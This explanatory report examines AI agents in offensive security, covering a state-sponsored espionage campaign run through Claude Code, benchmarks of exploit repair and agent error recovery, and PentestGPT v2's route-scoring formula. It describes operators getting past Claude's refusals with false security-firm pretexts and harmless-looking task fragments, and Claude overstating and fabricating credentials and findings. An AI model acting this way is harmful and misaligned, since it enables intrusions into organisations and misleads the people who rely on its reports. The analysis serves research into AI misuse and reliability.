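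False claims did not lower ARTEMIS's ranking, because the scoring formula adds points for the difficulty and severity of each valid finding and deducts nothing for invalid ones. The version that used several models came second overall, ahead of nine professionals. Someone still has to check every submission, though, and the score does not account for that work.

The 82% figure soon reached the US Congress. Michael Coates of Seven Hill Ventures cited an "82 percent valid vulnerability discovery rate" in a statement included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing. The figure is the share of the agent's submissions that were valid, but the phrase suggests that the agent found 82% of the vulnerabilities. Coates did not mention the version that scored 55%.

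### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic also testified at that hearing about a case in which an agent had made false claims to real intruders. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored and calls it GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

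The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks for separate instances of Claude, which ran mostly open-source security tools. The framework also tracked progress and combined the results. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. They also gave each instance a task that looked harmless on its own.

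Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested attack code, collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. It also kept structured files on discovered services, stolen credentials and the progress of each attack, so the operators could resume an attack days later or hand it to someone else. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

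Human approval was necessary at three kinds of decision:

- moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation
- using stolen credentials to reach other machines
- choosing which data to take out of the network and keep.

Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". The agent claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The company calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

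Anthropic's other accounts of the campaign differ on how often these errors occurred. Its shorter public post, which has the same title as the report, says that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or claimed to have extracted secrets that were in fact public. The post drops the report's word "frequently" and uses "occasionally" for both kinds of error. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said in a prepared statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models "frequently hallucinated", and gave false credentials and false claims of success as examples.

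The most common error was overstatement according to the report and outright invention according to Graham, while the post gives the impression that both were rare. The two errors affect recovery differently, because an agent that exaggerates the value of a real finding still has something to work with, whereas one that invents a password has nothing. None of the three documents gives a count, so it is impossible to tell which description is closest to the truth.

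### What validation cost the operators

According to Anthropic, the operators had to validate every result because they could not tell true claims from false ones by reading them. Graham told Congress that this took up operators' time and made the operation less effective. The burden grows with the number of claims, true or false, so it becomes heavy when an agent produces them quickly. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of ten people under one human operator, who would therefore have had ten people's output to check.

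The report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a vulnerability, writing attack code and gaining access, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks and the longest with the longest, people spent 3% to 6% as long as Claude did.

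According to Anthropic's post, humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If the times in the two examples are typical and each target counts as one campaign, approvals took between 8 minutes and 2 hours per target, which is very little time for an intrusion into a large company. In ten minutes, an operator can check a result by trying a password or searching the web to see whether a "secret" document is public, but can hardly retrace four hours of work. Operators may have spent additional time on longer checks, but the report doesn't describe any.

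Anthropic presents the approval points as decisions about how far to escalate, but they also came at good times to catch errors. Before exploitation began, a reviewer could reject a vulnerability that Claude had overstated. Before Claude used stolen credentials elsewhere, a reviewer could find that some of them didn't work and keep Claude from spending hours on work that depended on them. A reviewer deciding what data to take could notice that some of it was already public, which a login test would not reveal.

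In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude returned a list of the assets it had found and did not start penetration testing until a person had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a human checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work.

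Even with this kind of review, errors can build up for hours between approvals. A reviewer also sees only what the agent reports, so if Claude wrongly concluded that a password had failed or that a machine held nothing of value, the operators would probably never have known. The framework may have made this worse by hiding the wider attack from each instance of Claude, since an instance that sees only one fragment is less likely to notice that a claimed result contradicts another instance's findings.

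### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. Their most concrete complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that defenders can look for on their own systems, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, found nothing actionable in the report and said existing products could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. A specialist known as djnn, quoted by The Stack, objected that outsiders could verify very little of it, not even which tools the attackers used.

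Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, and had not wanted to make them public. Graham's statement to Congress also says Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. This reasonably answers the charge that Anthropic left defenders with nothing, at least for those with an agreement, but it doesn't help anyone else verify Anthropic's account.

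Publishing the indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy either. A network address can show that an attack came from a particular server, but not whether a person or a model chose the next step. In comments that CyberScoop reported, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the output was. Easterly asked for more useful evidence, such as prompts, code samples and failures. Klein's reply about indicators doesn't address this request, and anyone studying error recovery would need the missing details.

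Other critics thought the figure of 80% to 90% autonomy was too high. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that chaining complex phases of an attack without human validation remains difficult. Mitrokotsa took the invented credentials, which people had to correct, as a sign of advanced automation rather than true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible, including the need to correct false findings, but thought the account was probably overstated. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

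Mitrokotsa's objection and Anthropic's estimate may be compatible. Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. By that measure, an agent that spends an hour following up a password it invented has done an hour of independent work. The estimate is therefore little guide to how much of the work was useful. Claude could have carried out 90% of the activity while depending on people to keep it from going wrong. But frequent errors don't disprove autonomy, since junior staff also work independently and make mistakes.

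Anthropic's admission that its model made false claims, including made-up passwords, is one of the more believable parts of its report. Some critics questioned the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. A company with that aim would have little reason to mention such failures, although the admission also lets Anthropic reassure readers that fully autonomous attacks are still some way off. The headline figures deserve more caution, because Anthropic corrected one the day after publication. Its post had given the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The corrected version gives thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

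Even if every statement in the report is accurate, readers can't tell how often Claude was wrong, because the report gives no error rate and "frequently" could mean one claim in three or one in thirty. Without logs, outsiders also can't tell whether Claude discovered its own mistakes when a password failed, which would count as recovery by the agent, or kept using the password until an operator stepped in. The report doesn't explain why most of the roughly 30 targets escaped. Claude's false claims may have caused some of those intrusions to fail, but so may good defences or Anthropic's decision to ban the accounts.

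The evidence also concerns one company's models, used in a framework that nobody else has examined. Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how other leading models behave, but acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. The ARTEMIS results slightly support this view, because GPT-5 also reported a failed login as successful. Anthropic may also have had an incomplete view of the campaign. It could spot a false claim about a password if Claude's later attempts to use it failed, but not necessarily if an operator tested the password on another computer and dropped it without comment.

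### Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

Capture-the-flag puzzles have the most dependable check, because a wrong flag fails however confidently the agent presents it. Real targets have no flag, and even in puzzles the check covers only the end of the task, so an agent can build on several invented results before it submits anything.

A working login is the nearest equivalent in an intrusion, if the test is strict enough. ARTEMIS failed because it accepted a sign that appeared in both successful and failed logins. A better test would require something only a logged-in user could obtain, such as the name of the current account. For attack code, GTG-1002's framework had a system that registered when a target machine contacted it. That contact confirmed that the code had run on the target, and a model couldn't produce it just by reporting success.

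A second reviewer helps if they look at different evidence. An operator who tries the password independently will find out immediately if the agent invented it. Another model that reads the first agent's summary has no other evidence, and a model that repeats the original test may also repeat the misreading. Red-MIRROR, a multi-agent system from 2026 listed by He and colleagues, uses a majority vote to verify individual turns. Voting should help against random errors, but it does much less against a misleading status code, which is likely to fool most of the voters in the same way.

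### Later operations

By 2026, several attackers had built such checks into their operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One criminal group's workflow retested whether each finding gave working access before adding it to a report. Members of an extortion network tested stolen credentials in bulk before using or selling them. A lone hacktivist had agents vet findings from different AI models. A Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence and tested attack code on its own copies of the target products.

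These routines could reduce the work that false claims create for operators, even if the models still made as many. A program can test a thousand passwords faster than an operator can read about them, and a claim that fails the test never reaches a person. That would remove much of the burden Graham described to Congress. It would also help agents recover, since a failed test gives them an error they can detect and respond to.

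It is harder to tell whether the models themselves had become more truthful. The September report gives no error rate, and its account of cyber operations doesn't mention invented or overstated results. The problem may have shrunk, the new checks may have hidden it, or Anthropic may have chosen to write about other things. Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable, and the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones. Some operations ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, which would have been difficult if agents had constantly built on false results, although people still reviewed the results.

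The better evidence of improvement is indirect and comes from cyber ranges, where the network's real state determines whether an attack worked. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network without help, which an agent that regularly mistook failures for successes would have little chance of doing. False beliefs about their own progress no longer rule out a long attack by the strongest models, but a completed range doesn't show how many false claims an agent made and corrected.

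## Repairing failed commands and crashed exploits

An agent that notices a failed step can often repair it within the same run. It reads the error, works out a cause, changes the attempt and checks the new result, and it may repeat this cycle many times. Each cycle uses part of the run's budget, so whether the repair succeeds depends heavily on how much the agent learns from each one.

### Repeats, variations and fixes

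A plain repeat runs the same command again. A variation changes part of the command without evidence that this part caused the failure, while a diagnosed fix changes the part that did cause it. *TraceDance* (2026), a benchmark built from records of deployed agents, uses a similar distinction to score responses. If an error names a missing field, an agent scores 0 for retrying without the field, 1 for changing only unrelated settings, and 5 for making exactly the correction the error indicated.

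In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and asked for a file that would crash the program. One task needed a malformed image. Many of the agents' files began with the marker of a similar image format, so the program rejected them before it reached the flawed code. The test server returned only a code showing that nothing had crashed.

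One agent submitted 27 files with the wrong marker, then inspected its own output byte by byte, found the mistake and crashed the program on attempt 28. Another submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong marker, before its time ran out. From the 18th attempt on, its written reasoning repeated itself word for word. It kept varying the rest of the file but never tested whether the marker was correct.

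Of the 36 runs on this task, 20 started without the right marker. Seven of those corrected it later, and three of the seven succeeded, so fixing one error often exposed another. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the flawed function and described the flaw correctly. The task description had helped it do this, but most of the failures were failures to recover from errors.

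Some errors call for a retry or a stop rather than a fix. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the error names a bad value, it should correct that value. If it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. For some errors, such as a missing file, the right action depends on the context. Agents can retry too rarely as well as too often. After a temporary fault, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

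### Code that runs and code that works

An agent can get rid of every error message and still have an exploit that does nothing. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between error-free and working exploits on 12 vulnerable web systems. It starts each stage of an attack from the correct output of the previous stage, prepared by experts, so a model writing an exploit is given the flaw to use, and an earlier wrong choice can't explain a failure.

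Across nine models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, 69% of the exploits ran without syntax errors, but only 26% achieved the intended effect. The second figure is uncertain. The paper defines both figures as shares of all generated exploits, yet it reports that 1% of Qwen-Max's command-line exploits ran and 95% worked. Either the success figure leaves out exploits that didn't run, or one of the entries is wrong.

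Yang and colleagues found four causes of faulty exploits:

- The model left out required parameters in nearly half of the failed samples. For one exploit that needed twelve, GPT-4o supplied four.
- In about a third of cases, the model altered or dropped unusual characters that the attack depended on, apparently taking them for mistakes.
- Some exploits relied on files, scripts or web addresses that the model had invented.
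- Some misused an attack tool, for instance by giving it options it doesn't support. This was the main problem with command-line exploits.

A tool will usually reject an unsupported option, and a missing file normally produces an error. But a request with a missing parameter or a "corrected" character can be valid and still have no effect on the target. These are the two most common causes of failure, so the most common failures are probably the least likely to produce a useful error message.

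The benchmark's revision task consists of 36 exploits with syntax errors, so it doesn't test this harder kind of repair. A model has up to five rounds to correct each exploit using the error output. On average, the models repaired 62% of the exploits, and a successful repair took about two and a half rounds. They did somewhat better on single commands (66%) than on Python scripts (57%).

Yang and colleagues scored only whether the revised code ran, not whether the attack worked. The instructions asked for code that ran without errors or warnings, so a model could in principle pass by deleting the line that carried out the attack. They conclude that models have strong revision abilities, but they have shown this only for syntax. If the repaired exploits worked as often as other exploits that ran, only about 16% to 23% of the 36 would have worked, depending on how one reads the 26% figure.

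The same benchmark gives a rough idea of how much planning and execution each contribute to failure. GPT-4o, working through the stages in a fixed order, completed 31% of whole attacks. It completed 50% when the researchers supplied the experts' list of weaknesses, and 67% when they also supplied the experts' filtering of that list and their decisions about what to attack next. Correct planning thus removed about half of the failures. In the remaining third of runs, GPT-4o had the correct plan but couldn't produce a working exploit, even with the chance to revise it. These results come from one older model in a rigid scaffold with no fallback, so the proportions may well differ for other agents.

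### Why explicit errors are easier to repair

Unlike a silent failure, an explicit error shows the agent which step failed and often narrows down the cause. It also lets the agent check its diagnosis, because the message should change or disappear once the problem is fixed.

The best measurements come from ordinary tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials and made one tool call go wrong in most of them. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value. They did the same in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some apparent detections of wrong values may have been luck.

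Overall, agents reached the same end state as in an undisturbed run about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%). These figures combine different kinds of fault, and within each kind, noticing was associated with somewhat better recovery. The end state is also a poor measure for attacks, because it doesn't change when an agent only reads a wrong value, yet reading a wrong password is a real problem for an intruder.

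Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, made the same tool call fail at the same point and varied only what it returned. After an explicit refusal, agents reached the correct answer in 60.5% of runs and gave a false one in 16.0%. After incomplete data that looked normal, those figures were 42.0% and 35.2%.

A clear error message helps little if the agent can't act on it. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents recovered in only 6.6% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues then lifted a restriction that had kept agents from changing the file's permissions. DeepSeek-V4's recovery rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%. The message stayed the same, so the difference came from what each agent was allowed to do and whether it could work out how to do it.

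Agents can also set time limits so that a silent failure becomes one they can detect. On one of García-Carrasco and colleagues' tasks, the program under test sometimes hung without returning anything. One model set a time limit on 20 of its test runs, got 11 timeouts and used them to continue its search. A compressed version of the same model set no limits on its 12 test runs, and in two of its three attempts at the task, the first hang froze the agent until the test software shut it down. The researchers suspect that compression made the model less likely to set limits, but there were too few runs to establish this.

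### Stalling halfway through a memory-corruption exploit

Memory-corruption attacks, which use a flaw to overwrite parts of a running program's memory, rarely produce useful error messages. A mistake may show up only as a crash, or it may cause hidden damage that makes a later step fail.

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports tests of two agents on 28 binary exploitation challenges. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.3. All the challenges came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the agents were unlikely to know the solutions. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, of up to an hour each.

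| Challenges in which the agent... | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| triggered it | 26 | 26 |
| learned where parts of the program were in memory | 15 | 18 |
| captured the flag | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

Most failures came at the third of these stages. Operating systems place a program's parts at random positions in memory each time it starts, so an attacker often has to make the program reveal some of those positions before taking control of it. Claude Code never did this in 13 of its 17 unsolved challenges, and Codex never did in 10 of its 12. When the agents succeeded at this stage, they usually captured the flag.

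Fujiwara and colleagues report, without giving counts, that agents in the failed runs often tried to go straight from the flaw to the final goal. In one challenge, Codex gained control over what the program would execute next, but it had skipped the stage that would have shown it where to send the program. The program crashed, and Codex ran out of time while redesigning the exploit from scratch. This is closer to a planning failure, since repairing the last step could not have supplied the skipped stage.

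In other runs, triggering the flaw silently damaged the records a program keeps of its free memory. Claude Code triggered one flaw correctly, but the damage made every later stage fail. It didn't recognise the cause and kept retrying the same approach. The researchers suggest letting agents inspect the program's internal state after each stage, so that they can detect such damage before starting the next.

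Two follow-up experiments suggest that many of these failures were repairable. When the researchers doubled the time limit to two hours, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23, though some of the gain may come from retrying the unsolved challenges. On eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. The logs evidently contained information that the agents had failed to use the first time, but a real intruder may not get a fresh attempt.

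In web attacks, the main obstacle can be finding the flaw rather than repairing the exploit. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents on 30 of the XBOW web challenges. The best system identified the right kind of flaw in 23 and solved 19, so seven of its 11 failures came before there was any exploit to repair. Some of the other four needed a web browser, which the agent didn't have. Better repair would have helped much less here than on the memory-corruption challenges.

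### How often agents retry, and what it gains them

García-Carrasco and colleagues recorded the success rate of each successive attempt. Of the 340 runs that submitted at least one file, 48.5% succeeded on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed, the second succeeded 14.8% of the time, and each later attempt succeeded about 3% of the time. Of the 175 runs that failed at first, 55 (31%) eventually succeeded.

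Easy tasks drop out after the first attempt, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts, so the steep drop doesn't mean that agents got worse as they went on. Attempts in the same run also tend to share mistakes. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, 243 attempts would almost certainly include a success. But every file had the wrong marker, so none of the attempts could succeed.

Exact repeats of a failed call seem to be fairly rare. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the kind of fault, but they usually varied the calls, making three identical ones in a row after only 0.8% to 1.8% of faults. Very small models may repeat themselves more. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on models with under two billion parameters in which keeping a record of the failed call raised the chance of repeating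 it from 6% to 54%. Lost memory can also cause repetition, and *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) describes attacking agents that reissued commands they had already completed.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the definitions vary. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), for example, classifies a run as stuck in a loop when its last five phases are identical, which differs from counting consecutive calls to one tool.

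Persistent retrying is usually a bad sign. Kaynar and colleagues studied faults that retrying could not fix. Agents that retried the visibly failing call at most once reached the correct answer in 45.1% of runs, compared with 10.9% for agents that retried it three or more times. The retries may have wasted steps, but agents with no better idea are also more likely to retry, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the retries did.

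The same problem affects Bouchari and colleagues' evidence of correction loops. In one of their systems, a second model checked each proposed step and could send it back for revision. On hard challenges, it rejected about seven steps per unsolved run and four per solved run, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that failing agents get stuck in a loop with the checker. But unsolved runs were also longer, and the rejection rate per step was nearly the same, at 19% in unsolved runs and 16% in solved ones.

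In *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, Acosta, Nazim and colleagues tried to estimate how much time an agent lost to wasted retries in a single successful attack. The agent repeated identical scans, retried similar exploits without using what it had learned, and sent commands to the wrong program. A language model that read the logs estimated that the agent took about 50 minutes to reach the point where it could move further into the network, and would have needed 11 without the waste. Because both figures are a model's estimates and the 11-minute run never took place, they illustrate the problem better than they measure it.

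More rounds don't help much if the agent has misunderstood its target. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work out how a program behaves without its source code. Half of the 852 failed runs ended because the budget ran out, but giving agents a larger budget or making them persist solved only 10% to 15% of the failures that were retested. The failures clustered at the stages where the agent had to understand the program's logic. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) similarly reports that agents that couldn't understand the code submitted arbitrary inputs and ignored the available feedback. Doubling the time helped far more on the memory-corruption challenges, where Claude Code solved 5 of the 17 it had failed and Codex solved 7 of 12. The samples are small and the tasks differ, but the agents in those challenges had nearly always found the flaw already, so they spent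 the extra time turning a correct idea into a working exploit.

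## Deciding when to abandon a line of attack

Repairing a failed step makes sense only while the route can still work. An agent may abandon a route that needed only one more fix, or use up its whole budget on one that can't succeed. It often can't tell which mistake it is making, because a small error and a hopeless route can produce the same failure.

Three failed attempts are a fair reason for an agent to abandon an easy route, but almost no reason to abandon a hard one. Suppose the agent thinks a route has an even chance of being workable, and each attempt on a workable route succeeds 20% of the time. Three failures lower the chance that the route is workable to 34%, and ten lower it to about 10%. If attempts on a workable route succeed only 5% of the time, three failures lower the chance from 50% to 46%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so failures that share a mistake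 are even weaker evidence against the route.

### Too much commitment and too little

Premature commitment to a tactic is easy to find in agents' logs. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three stalled runs of the original PentestGPT design on two practice machines and found that the agent kept varying a tactic that wasn't working in all three. The runs used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and a person ran its commands without correcting them. In one run, the agent found a file whose name was the password, mistook the file's decoy contents for the password, and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. The 2023 PentestGPT paper had already noted that the system always tried to guess logins for one common login service, which human testers would not do.

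Endless reconnaissance is the opposite error. Lovelace and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 three times against a longer target, using the PentestGPT project's newer autonomous framework. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without breaking in. Each created 56 to 59 tasks, of which 24 to 26 listed what the target's services exposed and 27 to 32 tested for possible weaknesses. The final records of two runs contain no exploitation attempts, although a crash had erased one exploitation task from one of them. The third run made four attempts, none of which gave it access. The agent kept dividing its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions. It never created two tasks with the same objective, so it hadn't forgotten its earlier work.

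Agents can also dismiss a route without trying it. *AEGIS* (2026) describes an agent that rejected exploits because the target's version number didn't match, although exploits can work despite a mismatch. According to the paper, a skilled human tester would typically have acted differently.

People also persist with failing plans, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) summarises decades of research on it. Proposed explanations include the money already spent, the impression that a project is nearly finished, and personal responsibility for the original choice. A language model has no money at stake, but its context window fills with text about whatever it is trying. In *MazeRunner* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that this text keeps drawing the model back to the failing task. Deng and colleagues instead attribute the persistence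 to the lack of a difficulty estimate, because an agent that can't tell whether a route needs 3 more steps or 30 has little basis for abandoning it.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If accumulated text is the problem, a second model with a fresh context could review each failure. If the agent lacks an estimate, the scaffold could calculate one. Neither remedy is enough for an agent that has no other idea to try, and Lovelace and colleagues found signs of this too. In each of the three stalled PentestGPT runs, the agent had already seen information relevant to a way forward but never turned it into a plan.

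### How PentestGPT v2 scores a route

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2, also called Excalibur, to supply the missing estimate. The scaffold stores the attack as a tree outside the model's context window. Each branch is a line of attack, made up of observed facts, untested ideas and completed actions. For the branch it is considering, the scaffold calculates a task difficulty index (TDI):

TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

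All four quantities lie between 0 and 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- H is the estimated distance to the goal. The model guesses how many steps remain on each active branch, and the scaffold rescales the guesses so that the nearest branch gets 0 and the farthest gets 1.
- E is the strength of the evidence, averaged along the branch. A working password or control of a machine scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a public exploit 0.8, a software version with known flaws 0.5, and an open port or a guess 0.3.
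- C is the context load, or the fraction of the context window in use.
- S is the past success rate on the branch, smoothed so that a few early results don't push it to 0 or 1. The usual method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so three real failures give 1/5, or 0.2.

The researchers rescale the distances because models are better at ranking branches than at counting steps. In a pilot study of 50 logs, the models' guesses were off by 4.2 steps on average, but their order matched the true order fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. However, rescaling gives the same scores, 0 and 1, to two branches that are 9 and 10 steps from the goal as to two that are 3 and 30 steps away. The index therefore discards the distinction that Deng and colleagues say agents lack.

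The agent attacks the branch if the index is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. In between, the model receives the index and its four components and chooses which to do. If the index is above 0.8 after three attempts, the scaffold drops the branch, but can reopen it if the agent later finds a password that the branch needed.

Suppose an agent has failed three times to get into a service. The goal looks distant (H = 0.9), the evidence is weak (E = 0.3), the context window is half full (C = 0.5), and the smoothed success rate is low (S = 0.2). The index is 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.74, so the agent should gather more information. After two more failures, S falls to 1/7, or about 0.14. If the branch is now the farthest from the goal (H = 1.0) and the context window is 70% full (C = 0.7), the index is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 0.82, and the scaffold drops the branch.

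Another formula decides which branch the agent works on next:

priority = promise + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × TDI

Promise estimates the branch's chance of success, and it falls after failures and rises after successes. N is the number of actions so far in the whole attack, and n is the number on this branch, so the middle term favours branches the agent has tried less. After 40 actions, that term is 1.36 for a branch with 4 actions and 0.86 for a branch with 10. The 0.5 difference equals the largest penalty the difficulty index could impose, so the number of attempts alone may account for much of the agent's tendency to switch branches.

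### When the rule can drop a branch

The published formula makes branches harder to drop than the description suggests. The lowest evidence score is 0.3, so weak evidence can add at most 0.21 to the index. Distance can add up to 0.30, and past failures slightly less than 0.20. These total less than 0.71, so the index can cross 0.8 only if the context load supplies the rest. After exactly three failures, even the most distant branch with the weakest evidence crosses 0.8 only if the context window is more than 65% full.

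PentestGPT v2's memory component starts compressing older text as the context window approaches 40% full, because tests on three older models showed accuracy falling beyond that point. When the window is 40% full, the index cannot reach 0.8, no matter how many attempts have failed. So the agent may keep a hopeless branch while its context is short and drop the same branch later because its context is long, even though the target hasn't changed.

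The system that Deng and colleagues tested may not follow the formula exactly. When they used a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.8, it still wrongly dropped some branches. Under the formula, an index above 0.9 would require at least 19 failures in a row, even with a full context window.

The rule also guards better against premature commitment than against endless reconnaissance. Weak evidence alone raises a branch's index to 0.21, so the index can be below 0.3 only if the branch is also close to the goal and has gone well so far. When the index is between 0.6 and 0.8, the rule always requires more information gathering. The agent may move to another branch, but if the evidence there is just as weak, the same requirement will apply. On a target like the one where Claude Opus 5 failed, the rule might well have required still more checks.

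### How the search changed

Deng and colleagues compared how the original PentestGPT and v2 searched for a route on the 13 practice machines from the 2023 study.

| Average over 13 machines | Original PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Backtracking rate | 8% | 34% |
| Depth before switching, in steps | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Successful switches | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Branches dropped by rule | none | 4.2 |

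With a budget of 60 steps, an agent that uses 12.4 steps on each route can try about five routes, while one that uses 5.1 can try nearly twelve. Permanently abandoning a route after five steps would be a bad policy, since some attacks need ten. PentestGPT v2 can return to a branch it has left, unless the scaffold has dropped it.

The newer system may also have switched more wisely. Assuming one switch for each branch after the first, about 18% of the original's switches succeeded, compared with 38% of v2's. Any returns to earlier branches would lower both percentages. The difference could also come from v2's better tools and memory, which may have helped it make new routes work.

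The researchers tuned the system on 30 other practice machines, using the older GPT-4o, and found that more backtracking helped only up to a point. With no difficulty penalty in the priority formula, the agent backtracked 12% of the time and completed 68.4% of subtasks. With the penalty they eventually chose, it backtracked 34% of the time and completed 73.8%. Doubling that penalty raised backtracking to 51% but lowered completion to 69.8%, apparently because the agent was abandoning difficult routes that would have worked.

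The drop rule involves a similar trade-off. With a threshold of 0.7 after two attempts, the scaffold wrongly dropped 8.4% of branches, and the agent wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones. With 0.9 after three attempts, the scaffold wrongly dropped only 1.2%, but the agent wasted 6.9 attempts. The chosen rule wrongly dropped 2.8% and wasted 4.1 attempts. Overall completion ranged only from 71.2% to 73.8% across the five settings tested. The researchers picked the best settings using these same machines, so the results for those settings are probably slightly optimistic.

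### What each component added

The main ablation starts with a model that has only a command line and simple instructions, then adds three components one at a time. All runs used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

| Configuration | XBOW (104 web challenges) | Practice machines (13) | GOAD (5 machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + tree search and difficulty index | 77% | 11 | 3 |
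| + external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On GOAD, where better tools had made no difference, the search and memory components each added one compromised machine. This fits the idea that longer attacks depend more on choosing routes and remembering results, though one machine out of five is weak evidence.

Each row also depends on the rows above it, so adding the components in a different order could change how much each appears to contribute. For example, the researchers tested memory only in a system that already had tree search, and memory might have contributed more or less without it.

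The third row of the ablation adds the tree and the index together. Deng and colleagues conclude that difficulty estimates help beyond the tree structure alone, but the ablation never runs the tree without them. The tuning experiment comes closer to isolating the index's effect, since removing the penalty lowered performance by 5.4 percentage points. But the index still determined when to gather information, when to attack and when to drop a branch. Its full contribution could be larger than 5.4 points, or the remaining rules could contribute very little.

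### Forty-seven guesses and three tries

On Falafel, a difficult practice machine from the training platform Hack The Box, the original PentestGPT obtained the site's password hashes and tried to crack them by guessing. It failed 47 times with different word lists and rules, always assuming that it needed the administrator's password to log in. The site's login check had a flaw that let an attacker in without the password, but the agent never considered this possibility.

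PentestGPT v2 also began by trying to recover the password. As its failures accumulated, the index rose, and the agent looked for other ways past the login. Its knowledge base supplied a document about the relevant flaw, and the agent went on to take full control of the machine. The rising index led it to stop guessing, but it needed the document to know what to try instead. The original agent lacked that knowledge, so it might have failed even if it had stopped after three guesses.

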